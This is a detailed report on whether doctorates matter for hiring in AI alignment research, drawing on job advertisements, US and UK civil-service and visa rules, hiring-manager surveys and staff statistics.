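These advertisements are weak evidence against the idea that employers want doctorates mainly to impress officials. CAISI's research scientist briefs non-technical decision-makers, and UK AISI's researchers report to ministries and allied governments, yet neither institute mentions a PhD. METR expects its evaluation staff to communicate with regulators and lists good communication as an advantage, but it doesn't list a degree. The two employers that do mention a PhD are companies. The evidence is weak because civil-service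 rules limit what government institutes can ask for, and a government institute may have less need than an independent nonprofit for an author with a PhD to make its reports credible.

### Posts for theorists

Only ARC's post is designed for theorists. ARC wants people with a strong theoretical background in a subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science, or people with some theory and some experience of machine learning experiments. ARC does not mention a degree and says it is open to applicants with no research record. Applicants on the theoretical route take a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles at home, have a short phone call and then spend a day at the office.

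An applicant's research record makes a large difference at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC offers most people a visiting post of one to three months and expects to invite between a third and a half of them to stay. It expects to hire directly into permanent posts only people with a "legible research track-record", so a theorist with good papers can skip the trial. People usually produce such papers during a doctorate, but ARC's wording suggests that the papers would count the same without one.

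ARC's terms have been fairly stable. In 2023, it used the same test and the same rule about direct offers, and expected to keep about half of its visitors. It paused hiring in April 2025 and expected to resume around August.

In an older advertisement, Kosoy, a mathematician who works on a theory of learning agents, sought a researcher to join her. The money came from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that collapsed in 2022. Applicants needed a record of mathematical research that included proving "non-trivial original theorems". Kosoy expected the typical candidate to have a PhD in theoretical computer science, mathematics or theoretical physics, but wrote that "we do not require the diploma" and that she required the knowledge and skills.

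This is an equivalence clause that specifies what counts as equivalent. Kosoy can ignore the diploma because she can read the proofs. But a theorist may gain little from an employer's willingness to waive the degree. Few people prove original theorems outside a university, so nearly everyone who meets the requirement will probably have a PhD or be working towards one.

Programming is a separate obstacle for theorists at the larger employers. Anthropic conducts every interview for its alignment post in Python, OpenAI wants strong engineering skills, and UK AISI's three posts all call for experience with language models. An excellent mathematician who does not program would struggle to get any of these jobs, even with a doctorate. METR, by contrast, does not expect narrowly focused researchers to do much software engineering.

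### From the advertisement to the hire

The people an employer hires may differ from those its advertisement invites to apply. Several employers in the table tell people to apply even if they do not meet every requirement, so some of the stated minimums are less strict than they look. An employer whose advertisement names no degree could also receive hundreds of applications and hire only people with doctorates, and the table would not show this.

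Copies of job advertisements on other sites add errors. Gravityer lists a requirement of "3+ years" of experience for Anthropic's *Research Engineer Scientist, Alignment Science* that does not appear on Anthropic's own page. Hirebase lists two to ten years of research experience for METR's research post, but the full post gives no number. Built In labels UK AISI's alignment post "Junior", but UK AISI is open to hiring at every level up to principal scientist. Another site names Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, as the employer for Anthropic's alignment post.

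None of these errors concerns a degree, but an error that did could put a post in the wrong class. Eight of the table's fifteen rows, including both of Google's, depend on reposts. The wording of Anthropic's June post is probably accurate, because a different site gives nearly the same education line for the London post.

In the wider labour market, dropping a degree requirement from job advertisements can change hiring very little. *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024), a study by the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School, compared whom large American firms hired before and after they dropped degree requirements for some jobs. In those jobs, the share of new hires without a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points on average. Because firms had changed the requirements for only a small share of jobs, the policy made a difference to fewer than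 one in 700 hires across the labour market in a year.

Firms varied widely around this average. About 45% changed their advertisements without meaningfully changing whom they hired. Another 18% hired more people without degrees at first, then returned to their old pattern. The remaining 37% made a lasting change in their hiring. Dropping the requirement evidently lets managers hire people without degrees but does not give them a reason to, or a new way to judge applicants.

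These figures concern bachelor's degrees in a wide range of ordinary jobs, so they are a poor guide to the size of any effect in alignment. Alignment employers also start from a different position, since ARC has advertised without a degree requirement since at least 2023 and so has no recent requirement to drop, and METR can use work tests in place of the degree. The comparison fits better where an employer adds an equivalence clause but changes nothing else in its hiring process. If its recruiters still select the applications that list a PhD, the clause will make very little difference to who gets an interview.

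## Civil-service and visa rules that give the degree legal effect

In government hiring and immigration, a doctorate can change what an employer is allowed to do, whatever the hiring manager thinks of the degree. When the law favours people with a doctorate over equally able people without one, the advantage comes purely from the credential. Few of these rules require a doctorate. More often, they exempt people who have one from proving something that everyone else must prove.

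### US federal grades

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets minimum qualifications for federal white-collar jobs, which it grades from GS-1 to GS-15. OPM explained in a 2012 edition of its manual that the law bars agencies from requiring education for a competitive post unless OPM has decided that nobody could do the scientific, technical or professional work without it.

As of September 2026, OPM's *General Schedule Qualification Standards* let applicants for professional and scientific posts qualify through either education or experience up to a certain grade, and only through experience above that grade.

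| Post | Education that qualifies | Experience that qualifies instead |
|---|---|---|
| GS-11, ordinary professional | PhD, or three years of graduate study towards one | One year at GS-9 level |
| GS-11, research | Master's degree | One year at GS-9 level |
| GS-12, research | PhD | One year at GS-11 level |
| GS-12, ordinary professional | None | One year at GS-11 level |
| GS-13 and above | None | One year at the next lower grade |

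A new graduate with a PhD can therefore enter a research post at GS-12 without ever having had a job. An applicant without a PhD needs one year of suitable work, much less than the five or six years a doctorate takes. But the personnel office has to agree that the work was at GS-11 level, which is harder to establish for work outside government. OPM's *General Schedule Qualification Policies* (2022) requires agencies to judge the work itself, not the job title or salary, and to give unpaid work the same credit as paid work. A theorist who did unpaid research could use it to qualify if she could show that it was at the required level.

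OPM also allows agencies to rate an applicant one grade higher than usual for outstanding research that has led, or could lead, to a major advance. An applicant cannot receive one extra grade for research and another for a degree. The provision would suit a self-taught theorist with an important result, but its standard is far harder to meet than a PhD requirement.

An applicant must first meet the basic requirement for the occupation, which can include a degree. In August 2026, NIST advertised for someone to coordinate its work on AI standards, to be appointed as either a computer scientist or a social scientist. A computer scientist needed a bachelor's degree with set amounts of mathematics, statistics and computing, while a social scientist could offer four years of appropriate experience instead of a degree. The duties and the further experience required were the same for both, so a person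 with no degree could be eligible for the job as a social scientist but not as a computer scientist.

The rules are more flexible for data scientists and IT specialists. OPM's *Data Science Series 1560* accepts a degree or a combination of university courses and other education or experience. *IT Specialist 2210*, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's copy of the OPM rule, lets applicants qualify through either education or experience. An agency that wants to hire alignment researchers without degrees therefore has a strong reason to classify them as IT specialists.

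### How NIST's pay system applies to CAISI

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, uses its own system instead of GS grades. The system, which Nextgov's *NIST Looks to Speed Hiring* (2011) dates to 1987, has four career paths and pay bands numbered I to V. According to *Section 1*, NIST's January 2026 guidance for applicants, the pay band does not change the underlying qualification requirements.

The bands still help to explain why a doctorate has no formal value in most of CAISI's recent posts. For its research scientist post, CAISI required a year of experience at GS-12 level for band IV and at GS-14 level for band V. A PhD alone can qualify someone for GS-12 at most, so it is not enough for either band. OPM's special rule for research posts also doesn't apply, because it covers only professional occupations and this post is in the IT occupation. The grade and job category are enough to explain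 CAISI's statement that education cannot qualify an applicant, so the statement need not reflect a policy against credentials.

NIST used the same statement in a notice for CAISI's Frontier Assessment team, which evaluates American and foreign AI systems. The team asks for experience in technical AI research or building software but not for publications, so a good engineer without a degree or publications could qualify.

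CAISI's computer scientist post on its Partnerships team seems to be an exception. According to a repost of the notice, CAISI would accept a PhD, or three years of graduate study, in place of experience. This matches OPM's rule for GS-11. It presumably applies only to the lower of the post's two bands, since the higher one requires further experience at GS-12 level. A PhD would replace a year of experience.

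### The Chance to Compete Act

Congress passed the *Chance to Compete Act of 2024* to replace degree-based federal hiring with skills-based hiring. MeriTalk traces the policy to an executive order President Trump issued in 2020. The Act, which became law on 23 December 2024, changes how agencies test applicants more than it changes who may apply.

Until 23 December 2027, agencies must prefer technical assessments wherever practicable. These are tests tied to the particular job, such as a structured interview or a work exercise, and a subject expert may design and run them. An applicant's rating of her own skills is not enough. From that date, agencies must use such assessments unless the agency head certifies that they are impracticable for a given type of job.

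In the Act, Congress left minimum degree requirements in place but told OPM to review every post that has one, decide whether evidence justifies it, and recommend changes within a year. OPM's Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025 then told agencies to remove unnecessary degree requirements. But NIST was still asking computer scientists for a bachelor's degree in August 2026, and OPM's standards still included the PhD rule for GS-12 research posts that September.

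An undated OPM draft, *Group Coverage Qualification Standard for Professional and Scientific Positions*, would have added a third way to qualify at each grade, by passing a test of competence. Applicants for research posts could have taken the test unless the law required a licence or a particular degree. Anyone who passed would have met the minimum requirement, so at GS-12 a test result would have counted for as much as a PhD. The September 2026 standards did not include this option.

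Even good tests may change little at CAISI, which already accepts experience alone for most of its posts.

### The UK Civil Service

British law requires the Civil Service to appoint people on merit after fair and open competition. Under the Success Profiles framework, introduced in 2018, departments assess some mixture of behaviours, strengths, ability, experience and technical skill. A department can ask for a qualification if the job needs one, but the Civil Service has no general rule like OPM's that ties a grade to a PhD.

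The rules can even work against the degree. AISI says in its job advertisement *Cyber Security Researcher* that it has listed all the selection criteria for the interviews, in line with Civil Service Commission rules. An interviewer who follows that rule can credit skills a candidate learned during a doctorate, but not the doctorate itself unless it is on the list.

The same UK AISI advertisement gives total pay of £85,000 to £95,000 at level 4, rising to £125,000 to £135,000 at level 6. Roughly half is ordinary salary and the rest is a "technical talent allowance". The advertisement does not link the levels or the allowance to degrees, but a manager might place someone with a doctorate higher within the £10,000 range for each level.

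According to AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, applicants for technical posts send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments and have two to four interviews.

Some appointments avoid open competition. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), UK AISI approached the Commission in 2024 because the specialists it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission let UK AISI appoint a small number of people as exceptions, with conditions on the type of role and how they were recruited. The Commission later raised the limit on these appointments.

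The required safeguards include technical and behavioural interviews, and the Commission does not mention a degree. Hurried screening could still make credentials matter more in practice.

### An applicant with papers and no degree

Suppose Elena, an Argentine theorist, left university after two years of a four-year degree. She then spent four years as a paid researcher at a nonprofit in Buenos Aires. She has published six papers on alignment theory and reviews submissions for a conference.

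A researcher who is not a US citizen or permanent resident has little chance of a job at CAISI, with or without a doctorate, because its parent agency, NIST, accepts only US citizens for posts it opens to the public. She could look for work at an American lab or nonprofit, but would need a visa.

The usual work visa is the H-1B, which is for jobs that normally need at least a bachelor's degree in a specific field. The worker must have such a degree or its equivalent. Under the regulations, immigration officials can count three years of specialised work as one missing year of university if the worker has recognised expertise in the field. Elena is missing two years of university, so she needs six years of specialised work but has four. Her papers help to prove that her expertise is recognised, but they don't reduce the six years.

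If she had the equivalent of a degree, her employer would usually have to enter a lottery. Congress allows 65,000 of these visas a year, and a 2004 law added 20,000 for people with a master's degree or higher from an American university. A PhD gives no advantage over a master's in the lottery, and a doctorate from Buenos Aires or Oxford does not qualify for the extra visas. Under a rule that took effect on 27 February 2026, higher-paid applicants get up to four entries and the lowest-paid get one, so a frontier lab's salary could partly make up for having no American degree. Universities and qualifying nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the lottery, but their staff must still meet the bachelor's requirement.

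The O-1A visa suits Elena better. It is a temporary visa for people with extraordinary ability in fields including science, and it doesn't require a degree. Unless she has won a major international prize, she must meet at least three of eight criteria, which include scholarly articles, original contributions of major significance and judging other people's work. She has published articles and reviewed papers. It would be harder to persuade an official that her theorems are a major contribution and that she is among the small percentage at the top of her field. To do that, she would need letters from established researchers, many of whom would have doctorates.

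### Green cards

A green card gives permanent residence. Two of the green card categories that Congress created in 1990 are especially relevant to researchers, and Elena's lack of a degree matters much more in one than in the other.

The category for outstanding professors and researchers requires international recognition, at least three years of research or teaching, and an offer of a lasting research post. A company can sponsor someone if it employs at least three full-time researchers and has a record of achievement. Elena's four years at the nonprofit count towards the three-year requirement, whereas years in a doctoral programme would count only if she had finished the degree and her field had recognised the research as outstanding.

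A PhD has a clearer advantage in the second category, which is for advanced degrees and exceptional ability. A doctorate meets the personal requirement, as does a master's degree, or a bachelor's and five years of progressively responsible work. Elena has none of these, so she would have to prove exceptional ability, normally by meeting three of six criteria. The six include a degree in the field and ten years of experience. She might meet three with a high salary, membership of a professional association and evidence of recognition.

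For an ordinary application based on an advanced degree, the job must require such a degree or the accepted equivalent, so a post open to people with only a bachelor's degree generally doesn't qualify. Some employers may therefore ask for a higher degree for immigration reasons, even if the hiring manager doesn't care about it. A master's is enough to meet this rule, so it cannot explain why an employer would require a PhD.

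Applicants can have the job-offer requirement waived if their work is in the national interest. In January 2022, US Citizenship and Immigration Services told its officers to treat an advanced degree, particularly a PhD, as especially favourable when it is in a scientific or technical field and relates to work on a critical technology such as AI. This rule is the most directly relevant to theorists, because officers who cannot assess a proof have been told to give weight to its author's degree.

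### The same applicant in Britain

Elena could apply to UK AISI, since it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Security vetting may be more of an obstacle than her education, though not every post needs clearance. The lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten.

Elena would probably need a Skilled Worker visa. Since 22 July 2025, new applicants have generally needed a graduate-level job, but this requirement applies to the job, so she does not need a degree. A PhD can reduce the salary her employer must pay. Under the July 2025 rules, the general minimum was £41,700, or £37,500 with a PhD relevant to the job and £33,400 if that PhD was in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The employer also had to meet the going rate for the occupation, which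 was reduced by 10% for a relevant PhD and by 20% for a relevant PhD in one of those subjects.

This discount makes little difference at a frontier lab, where salaries are far higher, but it could determine whether a small nonprofit can afford to sponsor a junior theorist.

The Global Talent visa, which opened in February 2020, does not always require a job offer. Researchers can qualify by having experts review their record for a national academy. This route requires a PhD or equivalent research experience, which can be in industry, and a recommendation from an eminent person in the field. Elena's four years and six papers might be enough, but the reviewers would decide. A separate route for digital technology has no degree requirement, but it suits people who build products better than theoretical researchers.

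## What hiring managers say they look for

Since 2024, people who hire for AI safety organisations have described what they want in four published sets of interviews and surveys. None of the write-ups mentions a PhD. The most relevant finding is from a late 2025 study, in which managers said they learn far more from having worked with someone than from their credentials. Career advisers and researchers are the main advocates of doctorates, and they argue that the training prepares people to lead research.

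### What managers told MATS in 2025

The MATS fellowship programme interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last three months of 2025 to learn what skills their organisations needed, what limited their hiring and what applicants lacked. MATS chose the organisations, which included labs, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies, and concentrated on technical work. It describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't report how many interviewees held each view.

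According to MATS, the best evidence about an applicant is the hiring manager's own experience of working with her, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague with an established reputation. Managers learn much more from either than from credentials, interviews "or even publications". This is probably because a paper shows a finished result, while a collaborator also knows who had the idea, how long the work took and how much help each author needed.

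MATS attributes this to a shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can mentor only a few junior ones before the quality of the mentoring falls, even if the organisation has money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who can set their own direction and contribute almost immediately. If a team's only senior researcher has time to supervise three people, a bad hire uses up a third of that time, whereas nobody on the team notices what it loses by rejecting a good applicant. Such a team will tend to choose someone it already knows over a stranger who may be better.

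A doctorate is supposed to certify the independence these managers want, but they evidently don't take it as sufficient proof. They also put little trust in the usual letters from professors because "every professor says their students are brilliant", as one person quoted in the study said. They give far more weight to an assessment from a known AI safety researcher whose standards they understand.

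As a hypothetical example, suppose one applicant in five would be a strong researcher. If professors write glowing letters for 95% of strong students and 80% of the others, a glowing letter raises the chance that an applicant is strong from 20% to 23%. If a mentor recommends 40% of strong fellows and 5% of the others, her recommendation raises that chance from 20% to 67%.

A PhD student can get this better kind of reference if alignment employers know and trust her supervisor. She could get the same reference if she left before graduating, so the degree itself adds nothing to it. If her supervisor is unknown in the field, managers may largely ignore the letter even if she finishes the PhD.

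Doctoral students have more time than fellows to show that they can work independently. Managers told MATS that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who work well under close supervision. Several years of doctoral research should be long enough, though usually only the supervisor and a few co-authors see that work. Some organisations wanted even shorter trials, lasting four weeks and used purely for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates.

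A doctorate probably matters less for engineers who build safety measures into a lab's products. MATS found that labs rely heavily on their own engineers for this work because it requires senior software skills that people typically develop over years in industry.

Organisations also expect to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, as AI systems take over more of it. They expect to put more value on research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising directions, define a project and set priorities without constant guidance. Advocates of PhDs say a doctorate teaches this. If the forecast is right, employers could come to value the training more, even if they care no more about the title than they do now. But an American student who starts a PhD in 2026 would typically graduate after the forecast period ends.

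### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS had carried out a similar exercise in early 2024. Kidd and colleagues (2024), in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, reported on 31 anonymous interviews of 30 to 120 minutes with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others. They sorted the people whom organisations wanted into three types:

- Iterators run experiments quickly, learn from the results and choose the next experiment well.
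- Connectors develop new ideas that link theory to experiments, and may start a whole line of research. Paul Christiano, one of the theorists behind eliciting latent knowledge, is an example.
- Amplifiers have enough technical knowledge to be useful as researchers but are at their best managing people and projects or communicating.

Kidd and colleagues did not associate any of these types with a doctorate. They thought employers could recognise Iterators by their output. In their example of two postdocs who had spent the same time in academia, the better Iterator was the one with substantially more papers or code of the same quality. Both postdocs would already have doctorates, so the degree could not help an employer choose between them. Management experience was one strong sign of an Amplifier.

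Connectors were much harder to recognise. A few interviewees thought a programming test or a measure of general intelligence would be enough, but the most common view was that several experts needed to talk with the person, usually over some weeks. This favours people who already have access to those experts, such as doctoral students in alignment groups and MATS fellows. A self-taught theorist in a city without other alignment researchers may not have that access.

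In 2024, labs and small organisations mostly wanted Iterators, while organisations of 10 to 30 people prioritised Amplifiers. Few employers were looking for Connectors, because small organisations had usually formed around the ideas of a founding Connector, but most would make an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of important ideas. Academics rated Connectors more highly than labs or small organisations did. By late 2025, however, a majority of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years.

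These types do not fit pure theorists well. Most Connectors can design and run experiments, and Kidd and colleagues believed there were few openings for theoretical work not about current kinds of AI system. For theorists doing such work, the shortage of jobs was a bigger obstacle than the lack of a PhD. The interviews may have understated the value of new ideas. One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

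### The surveys by 80,000 Hours and BlueDot

In 2025, Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd surveyed 38 people who run organisations working on AI risk. They asked who their organisations would be hiring in the coming years, how applicants could prepare and which qualities were hardest to find. *Survey results*, which 80,000 Hours published that September, gives no figures for individual answers and does not mention PhDs.

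Respondents strongly advised applicants to publish work such as projects, blog posts or videos so that employers could see what they could do. They also recommended short courses and fellowships, including MATS. Several thought that a course or fellowship could give a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, enough background in AI safety to be hired, but they excluded technical AI research. The claim therefore does not apply to alignment researchers, and the write-up does not explain what else they need.

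Respondents found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. None of these is a research profile, so the survey is more useful for people who want to work in policy or operations.

BlueDot, which runs introductory AI safety courses, spoke with more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. The findings in its *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* resemble those of MATS. Managers had trouble finding people who could lead work independently and who cared about the risks from AI. They accepted either years of professional experience or a few impressive projects as a track record.

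BlueDot also combined the managers' answers into illustrative profiles. The research lead profile describes a recognised expert who has taken studies from question to publication and has "the publications and collaborations to show for it". Many people who fit this profile will have a PhD, because a doctorate is a common way to get the publications. But BlueDot does not list the degree, and a research engineer with a strong enough record would fit too.

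### The case for doing a PhD

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, 2024) gives the most detailed argument for a doctorate. It presents the view of Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher who enjoyed his own PhD, that a doctorate should be the default for people who want to lead research. He does not recommend one for most jobs in the field. He thinks someone who wants to become an excellent experimental contributor will learn faster as a research engineer on a good team.

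Gleave argues that mentorship during a PhD helps people learn to judge research ideas faster. Testing an idea can take six months, so a person working alone may learn only twice a year whether she chose well. An experienced mentor can often say at once whether an idea is promising, and why, so a student who proposes an idea every week gets many more chances to learn. A PhD also offers three to five years of funding and, with a relaxed supervisor, freedom to try two or more risky research agendas.

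Gleave considers the alternatives worse for this purpose because independent researchers usually lack a mentor, engineers at labs often carry out other people's plans, and nonprofits tend to have fixed agendas and junior staff. He adds that most research leads at the labs seem to have PhDs anyway.

This argument is about the training effect, and Gleave bases it on his own observation. In his replies to readers, he wrote that most people he had seen do PhDs under flawed supervisors became fine researchers, but he conceded that the admissions process "might be doing a lot of work here", meaning that some of the apparent benefit may be a selection effect.

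The 80,000 Hours guide similarly says that getting into one of the ten best machine-learning PhD programmes would put someone on track to become a research lead. It says the vast majority of research leads have PhDs, but that contributors can become leads without one. It also says an applicant would probably need to be first author of a workshop paper and third author of a paper at a major conference to enter even a top-20 programme. These programmes therefore select students who have already shown research ability. Gleave was one of the guide's reviewers, so the two recommendations are not fully independent.

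None of the fourteen recent safety advertisements described earlier strictly required a PhD, which makes 80,000 Hours less convincing when it says that many technical safety posts do. It also says that a PhD in mathematics or theoretical computer science is fairly common among theorists in industry but not always necessary.

Gleave and 80,000 Hours also disagree about timing. Gleave thinks a PhD looks unattractive to anyone who expects AI to transform the world within about five years. 80,000 Hours gives more weight to how well the programme suits the student, and points out that students can do useful work during a PhD and leave if circumstances change.

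### Replies from people without doctorates

Several readers answered Gleave by pointing to people who had succeeded without a PhD. One wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic often hired people with only a bachelor's degree, sometimes people with a master's, and rarely people with no degree. These recruits typically had some research or machine learning experience.

Another reader had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree, after publishing machine-learning papers with little mentorship. At OpenAI, a manager mentored them directly and they sought advice from other researchers, so a lab can provide at least some of what Gleave values in a university. The reader called their own case "quite unusual" and warned others against generalizing from it.

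One commenter suggested that five years as a research engineer would teach research skills about as well as most PhDs, and probably somewhat better. Readers recalled Google DeepMind as an exception that had required PhDs for research scientists, though never for research engineers. One thought the rule was loosening, and DeepMind's 2026 advertisement for a senior scientist is consistent with that, since it accepts equivalent practical experience.

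Some critics also doubted the quality of doctoral training. One argued that many programmes teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes reward fraud. Gleave agreed that students should avoid supervisors who do this, but replied that a PhD instils basic habits, such as comparing results with a baseline, repeating experiments and reporting uncertainty. He often found these habits missing from the work of AI safety researchers who had neither a PhD nor close mentoring.

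*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who quit a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany, describes the field as "very non-credentialist". It cites the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, neither of whom has a graduate degree. These examples show that a person can reach a top position without a doctorate, but not how often this happens. The essay also accepts that professors need a PhD, and that having one adds credibility in governance and could help people get promoted at some organisations.

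A personal contact also played a part in a hire outside alignment. OpenAI hired Gabriel Petersson, who did not finish high school, in December 2024, a year after rejecting him. According to Fortune (2026), he had worked in the meantime at Midjourney, an image-generation company, and a friend then connected him with OpenAI's research team. He says video demonstrations of his products showed employers what he could do. His story fits what managers told MATS, but a magazine is much more likely to profile a dropout who succeeded than one whom every lab rejected.

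### How far to trust the answers

The four studies drew on roughly a hundred interviews and survey responses in total. Because the field is small, some people probably took part in more than one study. The organisers chose whom to approach, and none of them published answers by type of role, so readers can't compare, for example, managers who hire theorists with those who hire engineers.

Agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a few organisations produce most of what the field publishes about hiring. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of this material, says that outside its section on grantmakers, it relies particularly on Ryan Kidd and MATS.

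MATS and BlueDot both have a stake in what hiring managers are reported to value. MATS concludes that fellowships are crucial for hiring and that employers value mentors' recommendations, and it provides both fellowships and mentors. BlueDot ends its article by promoting its own course as a strong signal of motivation. Neither would benefit from reporting that managers simply prefer people with doctorates. But MATS also reported a finding unfavorable to itself, that fellowships like its own are often too short.

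Employers' actions are better evidence for the main finding. METR spends money and staff time on paid work tests, and ARC does the same for visiting posts, as one would expect if they learned more from seeing people work than from reading their CVs.

Even so, managers may misdescribe how they choose. People in the field pride themselves on ignoring credentials, so a manager may not want to admit that a PhD impressed her, or may not realise that it did. None of the studies compared managers' answers with the people they had hired. Another problem with the 80,000 Hours survey is that its respondents run organisations. Barnes (2025) calls them hiring managers in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, a repost of the survey results, but the head of a large organisation may never see the applications that a recruiter rejects.

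The degree could also matter earlier. Before a manager can prefer people she has worked with, they need a chance to work with her, and fellowships are a common way to get one. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some receive thousands of applications per cohort, which leaves reviewers little time for each one. Theories of employer learning predict that a degree counts most under these conditions. Managers could therefore be right that they pay little attention to doctorates, even if doctorates help decide whom they get to know.

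## Who is hired: staff figures and training-programme outcomes

Anthropic says about half of its technical staff have PhDs. At the MATS fellowship programme, 13% of fellows in one 2023 intake and 10% in the next had PhDs. These figures do not show how much the degree helped applicants, because that also depends on how many applicants had one.

### Anthropic's technical staff

The company's figure comes from Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. Anthropic also says there that about half of its technical staff had no previous machine learning experience, and that "plenty of brilliant colleagues never went to college".

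The two halves may overlap. If they were statistically independent, a quarter of the technical staff would have a PhD, perhaps in physics, but no earlier experience of machine learning. Anthropic could have taken their degrees as evidence of ability and research skill, but not of knowledge of machine learning.

Anthropic's figure covers everyone in a technical job, and most of them do not work on alignment. The 2025 estimate of the field's size put Anthropic's technical safety staff at 40. Suppose the company had 1,000 technical staff, and half of the 960 who don't work on safety had PhDs. The overall share would be 52% if all 40 safety researchers had PhDs and 48% if none did. Both are "about half", so the figure is almost no evidence of how many of Anthropic's alignment researchers have PhDs.

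The page is undated, and Anthropic does not explain how it counted. It probably did not exaggerate, since it uses the page to encourage people without degrees to apply.

### Surveys of researchers

The company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024, and most were under 30 (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). The median age of new computing PhDs in the United States is just under 31, so most respondents were younger than a typical new PhD graduate. Some will have had doctorates anyway, especially from countries where the degree is shorter, but it would be surprising if most did.

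This sample probably underrepresents people with PhDs. AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong, an online forum where many people in AI safety discuss their work. A professor who works on the same problems but doesn't read the forum was unlikely to take part.

Older interviews with eleven safety researchers by Nonlinear, a small AI safety organisation, suggest a different pattern. Three had left PhD programmes, and almost all the others had a PhD or were studying for one. At least six were still students. Nonlinear warns that the eleven were not a random sample.

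The three who left had been good enough to get into a doctoral programme and had some of the training, but not the degree. One of them, William Saunders, left before writing a thesis, worked on alignment at the nonprofit Ought and later joined OpenAI's alignment team. A count of degrees would put him in the same group as someone who had never been to graduate school. If many researchers have a history like his, staff figures understate how common doctoral training is.

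### Why the staff share is not enough

A company where half the technical staff have PhDs does not necessarily favour them, because the people who apply to a frontier lab are not typical of the general population, where doctorates are rare. As an invented example, suppose a lab hires 100 people from 3,000 applicants, and 50 of the 100 have PhDs. Whether the lab favoured PhDs depends on how many of the 3,000 applicants had one.

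| Applicants with PhDs | Hiring rate with a PhD | Hiring rate without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 (a quarter) | 50 of 750, or 6.7% | 50 of 2,250, or 2.2% | 3 |
| 1,500 (half) | 50 of 1,500, or 3.3% | 50 of 1,500, or 3.3% | 1 |
| 2,000 (two-thirds) | 50 of 2,000, or 2.5% | 50 of 1,000, or 5% | ½ |

The lab ends up with the same staff in every row. In the top row, it hires people with PhDs at three times the rate of other applicants, and in the bottom row at half the rate. If *s* is the share of hires with PhDs and *a* is the share of applicants with PhDs, then

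ratio of hiring rates = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*a* / (1 − *a*)]

A staff page gives at best an estimate of *s*. Without *a*, nobody can tell whether the lab favours PhDs, ignores them or counts them against applicants.

Even when both numbers are known, combining figures for different jobs can mislead. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 scientist posts, and 800 of them have PhDs. Another 2,000 people apply for 50 engineer posts, and 400 of them have PhDs. The lab ignores degrees and hires 5% of scientist applicants and 2.5% of engineer applicants, both with and without PhDs. It therefore hires 40 scientists and ten engineers with PhDs, who make up half of its new staff. Overall, it hires 4.2% of the applicants with PhDs and 2.8% of those without. Judging by these totals alone, a PhD appears to raise an applicant's chances by half, although it made no difference for either job.

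Staff figures also depend on how long people stay. If a lab hired equal numbers of people with and without PhDs every year, but those with PhDs stayed four years and the others stayed two, two-thirds of its staff would eventually have PhDs.

### Who applies to MATS and who gets in

MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses of the MATS fellowship's selection data, includes figures for applicants. The analyses are unsigned, appear outside MATS's website and seem to be partly machine-generated, so they warrant some caution.

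In MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants at doctoral level rises from 20% in the sixth cohort to 24%, 27% and 28% in the next three. Yet MATS writes that the doctoral share has shrunk. That claim seems to rest on the tenth cohort, where the table shows 8%, but the percentages for that cohort add up to only 75%, and many of the missing applicants could be at doctoral level.

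If 28% of Anthropic's applicants were at doctoral level, as in the ninth MATS cohort, and half of the people it hired had PhDs, it would be hiring applicants with PhDs at about 2.6 times the rate of others. This is only an illustration, because a company that hires experienced engineers and researchers attracts different people than a fellowship does.

| Group | Number of people | Share with a PhD |
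|---|---|---|
| MATS fellows, summer 2023 | 60 | 13%, and another 10% studying for one |
| MATS fellows, winter 2023–24 | 63 | 10% |
| MATS alumni who answered a 2024 survey | 72 | 20% |
| MATS applicants, sixth cohort (summer 2024) | 1,184 | 20% "doctoral" |
| MATS applicants, ninth cohort | 1,296 | 28% "doctoral" |

The figures for the two groups of fellows come from MATS's reports on its summer 2023 programme and the following winter's. Many fellows were early in their careers, and 48% of the winter group were still studying for a degree of some kind.

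The available figures are not enough to tell whether MATS accepts people with PhDs at a higher or lower rate than others. The fellows are from summer 2023 and the applicants from a year later, and it is unclear whether the 20% of applicants classed as "doctoral" include current students. If the term covers only people who have finished a PhD, the matching figure for fellows is 13%, which would suggest that MATS accepts people with PhDs at about 0.6 times the rate of others. If it also covers current doctoral students, the figure for fellows is 23% and the ratio is 1.2. A sound comparison would need the same definition for the applicants and fellows of a single cohort.

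The selection formula for the 2026 cohort is more informative. MATS used a language model to score applications, with no separate score for a degree. For experimental work, research skills counted for 50% of the total, technical skills for 35% and soft skills for 15%.

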